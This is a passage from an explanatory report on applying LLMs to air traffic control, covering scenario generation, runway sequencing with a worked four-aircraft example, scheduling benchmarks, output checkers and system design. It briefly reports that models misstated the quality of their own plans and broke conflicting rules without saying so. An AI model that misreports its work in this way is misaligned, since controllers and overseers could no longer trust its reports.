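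Creating a chosen number of interactions was harder. When the researchers asked for between one and five interacting pairs among ten aircraft, most models did little better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with the higher targets, o3 stayed close to all of them, and GPT-5 was nearly perfect. The researchers note that four or five pairs is more than a realistic exercise would need.

These scores do not carry over directly to live conflicts. A scenario designer can avoid a problem by having an aircraft enter later, but a controller has to deal with the aircraft that are already there. The grid is also too coarse to show whether a model can tell a conflict from a safe crossing, because passes at 2.8 NM and 9.9 NM would both count as interactions. The models also had plenty of time. They could use up to 35,000 tokens for each scenario, which would take nearly two minutes at the 325 output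 tokens a second that Andriuškevičius and Sun measured on Groq.

### Writing exercises for trainee controllers

Those limitations matter little for creating training material, the job *AirTrafficGen* is meant to do. Training colleges need many exercises, each with particular conflicts at the right level of difficulty, and experienced staff currently write them by hand. An instructor could instead type a request for three aircraft in a line and a fourth climbing through their levels, then look at the result in a simulator.

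The model can also adapt an existing exercise. In one scenario, a trainee could solve a conflict by climbing an aircraft to flight level 280 as an intermediate step. When asked to make the exercise harder, the model added a fifth aircraft at that level, so the trainee would have to find another solution. This is good exercise design, and the 2024 conflict tests lacked this kind of complication.

If the model makes a mistake here, the trainee gets an exercise with an extra or missing conflict. That could waste a session or make an assessment unfair, so the exercise still needs checking, but nobody is in danger and there is no hurry. A program can count the interactions, return any errors to the model and repeat this until the exercise matches the request.

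A follow-up from the same research programme, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), sets out what evidence such a generator should have. It requires a model to pass every basic test for scenarios without interactions. GPT-5 met this standard when it received feedback on its errors, and came close without it. Requests such as "two aircraft in trail and a third crossing" are harder for a program to check, so the framework has controllers rate the results. It also assesses each model separately, so evidence about GPT-5 would not justify switching to Gemini.

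### Newer simulator studies and repeatability

The 2026 studies of LLMs resolving conflicts mostly used small or specially trained models. Xue and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center used GPT-2, a model from 2019. In their simulation, one aircraft had to reach a waypoint past five others. The model could only keep the aircraft's heading or turn it left or right by 22.5 or 45 degrees. A separate rule-based program called the model whenever it detected a conflict.

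Over 1,000 runs, GPT-2 reached the waypoint without a collision 65.9% of the time before training on the task and 94.8% afterwards. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of up to 96.1% for its deconfliction agent, but in the detailed results that figure is for an ordinary neural network with about 12,000 trainable values, which the researchers used for comparison.

GPT-2 succeeded in 94.8% of runs, but an untrained neural network, which was in effect choosing turns at random, succeeded in 64.3%. About two-thirds of the runs were therefore easy enough to survive by luck, and GPT-2 still failed in 52 of every 1,000. The paper does not give a separate figure for losses of separation, so its results are hard to compare with those of the 2024 study, in which doing nothing always led to a collision.

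For small drones, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) likewise reports that a model had high near-collision rates before fine-tuning and lower ones afterward. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (2026) tested how well six models judged whether situations were dangerous. GPT-4o achieved an F1 of about 0.93 on 94 invented scenarios, but the models did not have to propose a solution.

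As with radio dialogue, nobody seems to have published results for the newest models on resolving conflicts in a simulator. Given GPT-5's scores in *AirTrafficGen*, these models would probably not treat 500 feet as more than 2,000, and they might well resolve all 120 of the 2024 scenarios, though it is much less clear that they would do so every time.

The closest figures on repeatability for a recent model come from *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests how well LLM agents carry out emergency procedures in a simulated aircraft. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the 12 models, at 72.6%, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of the tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a success rate of 59.4% and succeeded in all three attempts on 42.5% of the tasks. Following emergency checklists is a different task from separating traffic, so these percentages do not estimate how well a model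 would do a controller's job. They do show how much a single run per scenario, as in the 2024 study, can overstate a model's reliability.

A more convincing test would give a current model the same conflict many times, in heavy traffic, with wind and with pilots who sometimes respond late or incorrectly. Controllers would also need to judge the solutions, because a system can avoid losses of separation partly by luck. The AI agents that Carvell and colleagues tested, which were not language models, had no losses of separation, yet the assessors noted occasions when the agents had failed to ensure separation.

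## Sequencing arrivals to a runway

Sequencing involves a whole queue of aircraft, whereas resolving a conflict usually involves two or three, because moving one aircraft in the queue changes the gaps around it and the landing time of every aircraft behind it. Four arrivals have 24 possible orders, ten have 3,628,800, and 20 have about 2.4 billion billion. After decades of work by mathematicians, ordinary software can already solve this problem well, so an LLM has to add something this software lacks.

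### The aircraft landing problem

*Scheduling aircraft landings* (Beasley, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2000) sets out the version of the sequencing problem that most researchers use. The task is to choose each aircraft's landing time so that it falls within a fixed window and is far enough from every other landing.

Each aircraft i has an earliest possible landing time Eᵢ, a latest time Lᵢ and a target time Tᵢ. If aircraft i lands before aircraft j, at least Sᵢⱼ must pass between their landings. The required gap depends on the order because of wake turbulence.

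The solver chooses the landing times xᵢ. It also chooses a value zᵢⱼ for each pair, which is 1 if i lands before j and 0 if not. If eᵢ and lᵢ are the seconds by which an aircraft lands early or late, and pᵢ and qᵢ are the costs of each such second, the solver has to

minimise Σ (pᵢeᵢ + qᵢlᵢ)

while keeping to these constraints:

- Eᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Lᵢ, so each aircraft lands within its window.
- eᵢ ≥ Tᵢ − xᵢ and lᵢ ≥ xᵢ − Tᵢ, with neither below zero. These measure how early or late it is.
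- zᵢⱼ + zⱼᵢ = 1, so one aircraft of each pair lands first.
- xⱼ ≥ xᵢ + Sᵢⱼ − M(1 − zᵢⱼ), which enforces the gap.

M is a very large number that lets zᵢⱼ switch the last constraint on and off. If i lands first, zᵢⱼ is 1, the M term disappears, and j must land at least Sᵢⱼ seconds after i. If j lands first, zᵢⱼ is 0. With M at 10,000, the constraint then only requires j to land no earlier than almost three hours before i, which is always true.

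The cost assigned to a delay is a policy choice. Maru (2025), in *A Graph-Enhanced Deep-Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Aircraft Landing Problem*, uses data from Paris-Orly in which the cost per second of delay changes after 5, 15 and 30 minutes. Lin and Yang (2026), in *Real-time optimal delay minimization algorithms for aircraft on a same runway*, simply add up the delays of all the aircraft.

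### An example with four aircraft

Suppose two heavy aircraft, H1 and H2, and two medium ones, M1 and M2, are approaching one runway. The earliest times at which they can land are 0 seconds for H1, 30 for M1, 60 for H2 and 90 for M2. The following gaps are invented, but they are close to those in Maru's data:

- 150 seconds for a medium behind a heavy
- 90 seconds for a heavy behind a heavy
- 60 seconds for anything behind a medium

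Each aircraft's target is its earliest landing time, every second of delay counts the same, and the latest landing times are too far off to matter. The table gives landing times in seconds for three plans, with each aircraft's delay in brackets.

| Aircraft | First come, first served | M1, M2, H1, H2 | 60 seconds everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0 (0) | 150 (150) | 0 (0) |
| M1 | 150 (120) | 30 (0) | 60 (30) |
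| H2 | 210 (150) | 240 (180) | 120 (60) |
| M2 | 360 (270) | 90 (0) | 180 (90) |
| Total delay | 540 | 330 | 180 |

A first-come, first-served order puts a medium aircraft behind a heavy one twice, and each time the runway is unused for two and a half minutes. Landing both medium aircraft first avoids both gaps, cuts the total delay by 210 seconds, and lets the last aircraft land two minutes sooner.

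The plan with 60 seconds between all arrivals has the lowest total delay, but it puts M1 only 60 seconds behind H1 and M2 only 60 seconds behind H2, where the rule requires 150. At that spacing, the wake of the aircraft ahead could roll an airliner. If plans are compared only by total delay, a program that ignores a safety rule will often seem to perform better than one that obeys it.

A solver can use a method called branch and bound to prove that 330 seconds is the lowest possible total delay without calculating all 24 orders in full. Suppose it has already found the 330-second plan and is considering orders that start with H2. H2 cannot land before 60 seconds, so H1 cannot land before 150 and neither medium can land before 210. Any order starting with H2 therefore has at least 450 seconds of total delay, and the solver can discard all six at once.

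The order M1, M2, H2, H1 also gives a total wait of 330 seconds, so the formula scores the two orders equally. H1 would then wait 240 seconds instead of 150, and H2 would wait 90 instead of 180. The airlines might still prefer one order over the other.

### First come, first served, and when to depart from it

Controllers often use first come, first served, which Maru describes as ordering aircraft by when they enter radar range. Maru suggests that it may still be used because better methods can take too long to update a schedule. It is also easy to explain to airlines, and controllers don't have to make one aircraft overtake another.

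A compromise is to limit how many places an aircraft may move from its first-come position. In the example, a limit of one place cuts the total delay from 540 to 450 seconds. A limit of two allows the order M1, M2, H1, H2, which achieves the full saving. It also rules out the other 330-second order, which moves H1 from first to fourth. Maru cites research that used a limit of three places, which makes the problem much quicker to solve.

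A good landing order depends on accurate predictions of arrival times. In *A Data-Driven Model Predictive Control Framework for Multi-Aircraft TMA Routing*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) used aircraft position and speed, weather and other data to predict when aircraft would come within 50 NM of Singapore's Changi Airport. On one day's traffic, the average error was about 170 seconds, which is longer than any of the gaps in the example.

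Suppose M2 is slower than expected and cannot land until 200 seconds. The order that was best now has a total delay of 550 seconds, because both heavies wait for M2. Switching to M1, H1, H2, M2 reduces the delay to 340 seconds. But if a controller has already slowed H1 to land third, it may not be able to make up the time to land second. Frequent changes also mean more radio calls. Maru describes a later version of the landing problem, by the original researchers, that accounts for these drawbacks by limiting how far a new schedule may depart from the old one.

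### Arrival managers

Many large airports have software for this job, called an arrival manager. It is a purpose-built system, and the basic design is older than LLMs. Details vary, but it generally works like this:

1. It predicts when each aircraft would reach the runway, from its flight plan, radar position and the wind.
2. It puts the aircraft in order, usually by predicted time, and spaces them according to wake category and the airport's current landing rate.
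3. It shows the sequence on a timeline and tells controllers how much time each aircraft needs to lose or gain.
4. It keeps updating the plan until an aircraft gets close to the airport, and then fixes its place in the sequence.

The arrival manager's plan is only advisory. Controllers have to carry it out, and they can overrule it, for example by swapping two aircraft or leaving a gap for a departure.

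In the example, H1 has to arrive 150 seconds later. If it is 50 NM away, slowing it from 250 to 220 knots delays it by about 98 seconds. The controller can add the other 52 seconds by vectoring it, or turning it off its direct route, so that it flies about 3 NM farther. A holding pattern would delay it too much, because one circuit usually takes about four minutes.

Sequencing makes arrival times harder to predict. In the Changi data, flying times inside the 50 NM circle varied by 204 seconds, compared with 81 seconds over the longer stretch before it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to holding and vectoring near the airport.

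Their research system plans each aircraft's route, speed and holding time, and requires a safe gap between aircraft along the whole route and at the runway. It chooses from a few fixed speeds because controllers give speed instructions in set steps. At a simulated peak of 36 landings an hour, replanning repeatedly over a short period took about a seventh as much computing time as planning everything at once. The researchers assumed that aircraft would descend as published, so the system did not have to manage their heights.

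Computing time was once a good reason to accept an approximate schedule. Lin and Yang report that CPLEX, a commercial solver, could not find the best schedule for 100 aircraft on two runways within an hour, while their own algorithm found it in less than ten seconds by using known patterns in the separation rules. Maru's neural network takes under a second but cannot guarantee the best schedule. The paper's abstract reports 38% higher runway throughput than first come, first served. None of these systems uses a language model, and any LLM that proposes sequences has to compete with them.

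### Asking an LLM for the sequence

The simplest way to use an LLM here is to paste in the aircraft, times and required gaps and ask for a schedule. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of request on 200 planning tasks of ten types. Six models had to produce plans without a solver, and a separate program checked every constraint. None of the tasks involved landing aircraft, but two types resemble it. In job-shop scheduling, jobs share machines much as aircraft share a runway, and in vehicle routing, deliveries have to arrive within time windows. The first three columns of results give the share of plans that met every constraint.

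| Model | All tasks | Job-shop scheduling | Vehicle routing | Tasks with a misreported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65% | 95% | 65% | 22 of 200 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 80% | 80% | 24 of 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 80% | 10% | 24 of 200 |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 60% | 75% | 26 of 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 80% | 10% | 20 of 200 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 44.5% | 65% | 10% | 34 of 200 |

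GPT-5.2-pro's 95% represents 19 valid plans out of 20, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 25%. In vehicle routing, the most common mistake was ignoring the time windows.

The valid plans were usually good, with average scores between 89% and 96% of the best possible. The models were better at finding an efficient plan than at obeying all the rules, but obeying the rules matters more on a runway. They also misreported how good their own plans were in at least a tenth of the tasks. In one, GPT-5.2-pro produced a correct assignment but gave a total 2.3 times the true figure.

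The OpenAI models could use up to 55,000 tokens for reasoning. Generating that many at Groq's 325 tokens a second would take almost three minutes, enough time for three of the four aircraft in the example to land. In 18 of the 1,200 attempts, a model used its whole allowance without giving an answer.

These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and current ones would surely do better. With four aircraft, a current model could work through all 24 landing orders. But a solver already finds the best order and proves that it is the best, and Tso and colleagues say that having a model formulate the problem for a solver is more reliable in most applications.

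### Asking an LLM to write the mathematics

Stating the problem for a solver seems a better use of an LLM. An airport planner could describe the local rules in ordinary language, the LLM could turn them into formulas, and a solver could find the sequence. The solver will satisfy every constraint it receives, but the LLM may leave out a rule when it writes the formulas.

In *Peering Inside the Black Box* (October 2025), Refai and Ahmed gave GPT-5 and two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and DeepSeek Math 7B, descriptions of four planning problems and asked for the formulas. The hardest was the aircraft landing problem. Refai and Ahmed compared each answer with a correct version and ran it through Gurobi, a commercial solver. The table gives the share of the required constraints that each model included for aircraft landing.

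| Prompt | GPT-5 | LLaMA 3.1 8B | DeepSeek Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic instructions | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2. Act as an expert | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3. Think step by step | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4. Reason as in a program | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5. Draft three versions, choose the best | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 6. Variables, objective and constraints in separate steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

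All the models handled the time windows well but had trouble with separation. With the first four prompts, GPT-5 stated the separation rules only in part. LLaMA misapplied or reversed them, and DeepSeek tended to oversimplify them. A reversed rule could require 150 seconds for a heavy aircraft behind a medium one and only 60 seconds for a medium aircraft behind a heavy one.

With the fourth prompt, DeepSeek included every constraint but only a quarter of the decision variables, and its solution was still far from the best one.

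GPT-5's incomplete versions still got a perfect score for solution quality, which the test data made possible. The three aircraft had target times of 4, 8 and 14, and the largest gap required between any two was 4. All three could therefore land exactly on target without breaking a separation rule, for a total penalty of zero. A version with no separation rules would have found the same schedule.

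If the second aircraft's target had been 5 instead of 8, an incomplete version could have landed it one time unit after the first, although the rule required two. It would still have reported a penalty of zero, while a correct version would have had to include some delay. A useful test therefore needs traffic heavy enough for the separation rules to affect the answer.

Another weakness of the paper's solution scores is that the formula divides by the best possible objective value, which is zero for this problem, so it is unclear how the researchers calculated scores for the other two models. They also report a correlation of 0.92, across all four problems, between errors in the constraints and poor solutions, but one extreme result, from LLaMA on a different problem, probably accounts for most of it. The counts of missing constraints are more informative than the scores or the correlation.

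### Results from 2026

Newer models are much better at mathematics and code, and several studies from 2026 show what they can do with scheduling. *Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis* (Haji, Delarosa Quiros and Najafirad, 2026) includes the aircraft landing problem. The LLMs wrote complete Python programs, which had ten seconds to search for a schedule in each case. Each schedule was scored against the best known one, with 1 for matching it and zero for an invalid schedule.

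| Method | Valid schedules | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat, one attempt | 3% | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one attempt | 14% | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini, one attempt | 93% | 0.62 |
| o3-mini (high effort), one attempt | 97% | 0.81 |
| FunSearch with GPT-5-mini, repeated attempts | 97% | 0.88 |
| The paper's own method, repeated attempts | 97% | 0.87 |

The reasoning models, including GPT-5-mini, did far better than GPT-5 Chat, which is a larger model than GPT-5-mini. Running each program on practice cases and letting the LLM revise it raised GPT-5-mini's score from 0.62 to almost 0.9, for less than a dollar a run. A published conventional method scored 0.60. But even the best programs failed to produce a valid schedule in about one case in 29, so their output would still need checking.

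By November 2026, LLM coding agents had found better schedules than any previously published in three families of scheduling problems, according to *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026). In a variant with transport robots, they improved seven of ten cases in one set but none in another, where a commercial solver did better. The agents did best when a problem had a structure that a general solver does not exploit. Lin and Yang's fast algorithm shows that runway separation has such a structure, so an agent might well write a good sequencing program.

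Other studies suggest where these programs are likely to go wrong. *FrontierOR* (2026) reports that LLM-written programs for large planning problems usually ran but had trouble meeting the constraints as the problems grew. *OPT-Engine* (2026) reports that models handled complicated wording but became much less accurate when even simple constraints were added to textbook problems. The models seemed to rely on versions of the problems familiar from their training data.

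This is a concern for a real airport. The basic landing problem has been in textbooks and on university websites for decades, and current models can probably write it out correctly. There are fewer examples of rules such as "leave an extra 30 seconds after every fourth landing so that a vehicle can inspect the runway", and a model might omit one without warning.

The same LLM can't be relied on to find the omission either. According to *Opt-Verifier* (2026), LLMs can find errors in the code for a solver but hardly any in the mathematical model behind it. People make such mistakes too. One of the separation constraints printed in Maru's paper lacks the term with M. Read literally, it requires each of two aircraft to land some time after the other, which is impossible. A solver given that constraint would report that no schedule exists. A missing separation rule is more dangerous because the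 solver still returns a plausible schedule with a low objective value.

*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) compares ways of dividing work between an LLM and a solver, using GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 4,577 cases. It favours having the LLM state the problem and leaving the search to the solver, because asking the LLM to speed up the search can add risk. None of these studies tests the best models of December 2026 on aircraft landing.

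### Asking an LLM to explain a solver's answer

An LLM could also help people understand the sequence without changing it. A controller might reasonably ask why H1, the first to arrive, has to land third, but a solver's output is only a list of times.

The LLM can find a real answer by running the solver again with H1 fixed in first place. The best order would then have a total delay of 450 seconds, 120 more than without that constraint. The controller can then decide whether the extra delay is justified, perhaps because H1 is short of fuel.

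Without this second calculation, the LLM might reply that H1 is further from the runway than M1. That sounds plausible but is false, since H1 could land 30 seconds before M1. The mistake doesn't change the sequence, but it could lead a controller to accept a bad sequence or reject a good one. An explanation should therefore include the comparison that supports it, with figures copied from the solver.

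Using an LLM to explain the plan carries less risk than the other two uses, as long as the explanation cannot alter the plan. The task also suits an LLM because it can handle the same question phrased in many ways. The scheduling studies discussed here did not test this use with controllers, so it is unclear whether controllers would find the explanations useful when busy.

### Checking a proposed sequence

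Wherever a sequence comes from, a short ordinary program can check it before a controller acts on it:

1. Confirm that every expected arrival appears exactly once and that no unknown callsign does.
2. Confirm that each landing time is within the aircraft's window.
3. For every pair in which i lands before j, confirm that xⱼ − xᵢ ≥ Sᵢⱼ.
4. Recalculate the total delay from the landing times, ignoring any total that the LLM reports.

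Checking for unknown names is worthwhile because LLMs can invent them. In one type of task that Tso and colleagues set, the most common error was putting items into bins that did not exist.

The table applies the third step to the plan with 60 seconds everywhere.

| Pair | Actual gap | Required gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, then M1 | 60 | 150 | Fail |
| H1, then H2 | 120 | 90 | Pass |
| H1, then M2 | 180 | 150 | Pass |
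| M1, then H2 | 60 | 60 | Pass |
| M1, then M2 | 120 | 60 | Pass |
| H2, then M2 | 60 | 150 | Fail |

The program should reject the whole plan if a single pair fails. Twenty aircraft make only 190 pairs, so the check is practically instant.

When landings and take-offs share a runway, checking each aircraft only against the one directly ahead can miss a gap that is too short. Suppose H1 lands, another aircraft takes off 60 seconds later, and M1 lands 60 seconds after that. If the rules allow 60 seconds between a landing and a take-off, both neighbouring gaps are long enough, but M1 is only 120 seconds behind H1 and needs 150, which testing every pair would catch. For landings alone, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Scheduling problems of aircraft on a same runway and dual runways* that checking against the aircraft directly ahead is sufficient, under certain assumptions about the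 gaps.

The checker has to be independent of the LLM. If the same model writes both the formulas and the checker, it may leave the same rule out of both, and the checker will not catch the omission. A person should write the checker, taking the required gaps directly from the airport's approved table.

A sequence can pass the check and still be inefficient, as the first-come, first-served sequence does in the example. The check covers only the runway, so two aircraft with well-spaced landing times could still come into conflict 20 miles out. Controllers would need to keep them apart on the way in, as they do now.

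Small timing errors can also violate the required spacing. If M1 should land exactly 150 seconds behind H1 but arrives five seconds early, the actual gap is too short even though the planned gap was long enough. Maru's version of the problem includes a safety buffer for this reason. Adding ten seconds to every gap would raise the total delay of the M1, M2, H1, H2 plan from 330 to 390 seconds.

No check of this kind can detect wrong input data. If someone had recorded H1 as a medium, the solver would require only 60 seconds behind it and would choose the order H1, M1, M2, H2, with a total delay of just 180 seconds. M1 would then follow a heavy aircraft by 60 seconds, and the checker would pass the plan because it would take the required gap from the same record. It would also pass a sequence that left out an aircraft missing from the list of expected arrivals. Comparing the list with radar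 and with a separate record of aircraft types would catch some of these errors, but only if the second source did not copy its data from the first.

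## Choosing between a general-purpose chatbot and a purpose-built system

A general-purpose chatbot and a purpose-built system can use the same LLM. They differ in the software around the model and in who controls it, so a better model will not necessarily make a chatbot as suitable for air traffic control as a purpose-built system.

| Property | General-purpose chatbot | Purpose-built system | Would a more capable model remove the difference? |
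|---|---|---|---|
| Live radar, flight plans and weather | Only what the user enters or the product happens to look up | Developers connect the data the task needs | No |
| Hard constraints | Instructions make compliance more likely | A solver or checker can enforce them | Partly, by breaking fewer rules |
| Same answer to the same input | The user cannot ensure it | Developers can usually arrange it | No |
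| Guaranteed response time | Varies with the answer and the load on the service | Developers can set a deadline and a fallback | No |
| Version changes | The supplier decides | The operator can decide | No |
| Defined range of conditions | None | Developers can state one and enforce it | Partly, by coping with more situations |
| Evidence from testing | Mostly from other tasks | Can come from the task itself | No, but anyone can test a general model on the task |

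### Live data and hard constraints

Xue and colleagues point out that LLMs can access external software only through tool calling. Someone therefore has to build and maintain the connection to radar, flight plan and weather data, however capable the model is.

Connecting a language model to a purpose-built system can also introduce errors. Xue and colleagues tested how well small open models turn plain-language requests, such as one to lower an aircraft to 27,000 feet, into commands for the BlueSky simulator. The best, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, got 43% right in a single step and 71% when one step chose the command and another filled in the details. Larger models would probably do better. A program can reject a command that is badly formed or names an unknown aircraft, but it cannot easily tell that the controller meant a different aircraft.

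A solver must follow the separation rules it is given, as in the landing example, while an LLM may break them. Better models break them less often, but even a perfect test score does not guarantee that the next answer will follow the rules.

Solvers and LLMs also differ when the rules contradict each other. Suppose a planner wants three aircraft to land within four minutes, with 150 seconds between landings. The two gaps take five minutes, so a solver will report that no schedule exists, but an LLM may break one of the rules without mentioning it. *ConInstruct* (2025) tested six LLMs with contradictory instructions. Across 3,600 responses, the models usually failed to acknowledge the contradiction, even though they could detect such contradictions.

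### The same answer twice

Engineers need repeatable output to reproduce a fault and confirm that they have fixed it. Even at a temperature of zero, a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to the way servers group requests.

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order can affect the total because computers round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

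The differences inside an LLM are much smaller than this. But if "two" and "three" are almost equally probable as the next word of a flight level, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher. The LLM then bases the rest of its answer on the new word.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but users cannot control which batch their request joins. A controller could therefore get a different answer to the same question because other people were using the service at the same time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites tests in which accuracy on the same tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at zero temperature. This variation was still a problem in November, when *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) proposed reducing it through training.

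The software developer Simon Willison notes that Thinking Machines Lab published code to fix the batching problem. An operator that runs its own copy of a model can apply such a fix, but a chatbot's users have to rely on the supplier to apply it.

Even perfect repeatability only helps when inputs are identical, and traffic situations hardly ever repeat exactly. Xue and colleagues found GPT-2 hard to train partly because small changes in how it represented its input could cause disproportionately large changes in its behaviour. A model might give the same sensible answer every time an aircraft is 44 NM from a crossing point, but a different answer at 43.9 NM. Tests therefore need to include many slightly different versions of each situation as well as exact repeats.

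### Response time and version changes

*AviationLMM* (2026), a proposal for a large aviation model, calls for response times from under a second to a few seconds for an assistant to sector controllers. A good average is not enough, because an assistant that usually replies in two seconds but occasionally takes 40 may answer after the controller has had to act. Response time depends on the length of the answer and, on a shared service, on how busy the service is. More capable models often reason at greater length, which can make them slower.

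Developers can limit the length of a model's answer to get it faster, but the model may need that text to work out what to do. Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Autonomous Tactical Deconfliction*, found that a 7-billion-parameter model took at least three seconds per drone when it could write up to 1,024 tokens. Replies of around 50 tokens were quicker but unreasonable.

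Solvers can be slow too, as Lin and Yang found with 100 aircraft. But developers can stop a solver at a deadline and use the best valid plan it has found so far, if there is one, whereas an unfinished answer from an LLM may be useless.

With a chatbot, the supplier also decides when to replace the model or change its standing instructions. Business customers can often choose a fixed version, but suppliers eventually retire old ones. A new version or new instructions may improve a model's answers overall but make it worse at a particular task, as happened with CHATATC and exact dates. An operator can avoid unwanted changes by keeping its own copy of an open model, but it must then maintain that copy and may fall behind the newest models.

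### Range of conditions and test evidence

Developers of a purpose-built system can state the conditions it is meant for. For example, Xue and colleagues' conflict resolver steers one aircraft past five others. This range is very narrow, but an ordinary program could check whether the traffic fits it and return the problem to the controller if there are more than five others. A chatbot will answer a question about any number of aircraft, often in the same confident tone. A more capable model would get more of these answers right, but the user would still not know which situations it could handle reliably.

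Test results are also easier to interpret for a system with one job. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested a virtual radar controller in exercises with European controllers, according to its *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control*. Carvell and colleagues graded their AI agents with an assessment based on the one trainee controllers take. DLR's *Safe use of automatic radiotelephony understanding in air traffic control* (2023) reports a safety assessment which found that adding speech recognition to a controller's workstation created no additional safety risks.

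Researchers can test a general-purpose model on a control task too, as Ghazanfari and colleagues did, but their results apply to the particular models, prompts and settings they tested. If the supplier replaces the model, the operator has to repeat the tests.

### Explaining a solver's output

An operator can use an LLM in at least four designs, which differ in how much authority they give the LLM. In the least risky design, a solver and the controller make the decision, and the LLM explains the solver's output.

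In the crossing conflict described earlier, a solver might propose descending Skyline 214 to flight level 330. If the controller asks why the solver did not propose a turn, the LLM should request a calculation of the turn's effect before answering, as it should when explaining a landing sequence.

Without that calculation, the LLM might report a blocking aircraft to the west that doesn't exist. The controller could still accept the descent safely, but might then avoid a good turn a minute later, when another aircraft needed flight level 330. An LLM can therefore affect what the controller does next even if it cannot change the plan. The software can reduce this risk by showing on the radar display the aircraft and distances that support each explanation.

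### Ranking safe solutions

The second design lets the LLM influence the choice among solutions that other software has already found to be safe. DLR's Air-traffic-control Language Interface (ALI) works this way. Berro, Deligiannaki and colleagues developed the method as part of research into running an en-route sector with one controller instead of the usual two (*Leveraging Large Language Models as an Interface to Conflict Resolution*, 2025).

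In workshops, controllers named conflict resolution as an important task for automation to support. Existing solvers find solutions that are good by a fixed measure, such as the least extra distance, but controllers' preferences change with the situation. A controller who normally prefers level changes might want to avoid them for half an hour because of turbulence above. ALI lets controllers write such preferences as rules in ordinary language.

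Berro, Stefani and Christensen (2026) released the software in January. Its instructions, DLR's *ALI, the Air-traffic-control Language Interface*, describe a demonstration in BlueSky with two aircraft on a collision course:

1. The software detects the conflict.
2. A conflict-resolution tool generates a list of possible solutions.
3. The LLM removes solutions that break the controller's filtering rules.
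4. The LLM sorts the rest according to the controller's preferences.
5. The software schedules the commands for the best solution.

Suppose the tool lists a descent, a left turn and a climb as solutions, and the controller's rules are "no climbs" and "prefer level changes". The LLM should remove the climb and put the descent first. If it puts the turn first instead, the controller gets a less convenient solution, but the aircraft still stay apart. This is the design's main strength, and it depends on the tool having correct traffic data. The software should confirm that the LLM's choice is on the original list, so that the LLM cannot add a new solution.

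Berro and colleagues tested the method on invented sets of rules and solutions. The LLM succeeded in most cases and seemed to understand the task, but its failures revealed limitations that the researchers say future systems must take into account. The software's instructions list two models from 2024, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. According to the same instructions, the tests for repeatable output will probably fail on some set-ups.

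An LLM could still remove every solution here, leaving the controller with no options as the conflict approached. It could also apply an old preference after the turbulence had passed. The *ConInstruct* results suggest that contradictory rules are another danger. The demonstration's last step schedules the commands without listing any approval by the controller, which is harmless in a simulator but would be a serious omission in a control room.

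In a related design, the LLM turns the controller's requests into constraints for a solver. If the controller wants to keep Skyline 214 out of a storm and the LLM omits that constraint, the solver may route the aircraft through the storm. The LLM should be able to add constraints but not to edit or remove the separation rules. A mistaken extra constraint could still leave the solver with no solution, so the software should show the controller each new constraint in words before using it.

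### Fine-tuning a model to propose actions

In the third design, the LLM itself proposes what an aircraft should do. The most detailed recent test involves small delivery drones. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (March 2026) describes how researchers at George Washington University trained Qwen-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, to instruct each drone to speed up, hold its speed or slow down.

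Drone operators rarely publish traffic data, so the researchers generated their own in BlueSky. They simulated 20 to 30 drones at a time over Frisco, Texas, on four to six routes that merged in two places and crossed in one. They modelled the drones on two types, one from Google's Wing and one from Amazon. At each step, a program with hand-written rules chose one of the three actions based on a drone's speed, its distance to the next waypoint and the two closest drones ahead of it. This produced more than 38,000 examples in under ten minutes.

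Other software turned the numbers into text. A speed of 12.86 metres a second became "medium", and a distance of 1,774.78 metres became "very safe", with the exact figure in brackets. The prompt also included comparisons between drones, such as one moving moderately faster than another. The model had to reply with a fixed opening phrase and one of the three actions.

The researchers compared two ways of training the model. Both left its original values unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones.

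- Supervised fine-tuning showed the model each description with the rule program's answer. The penalty for each answer is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct text. If p is 0.25, the penalty is 1.39, and if p is 0.9, it is only 0.11. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.
- Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) had the model generate four answers to each description. A formula scored each one for its wording and for whether the action matched the rule program's. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

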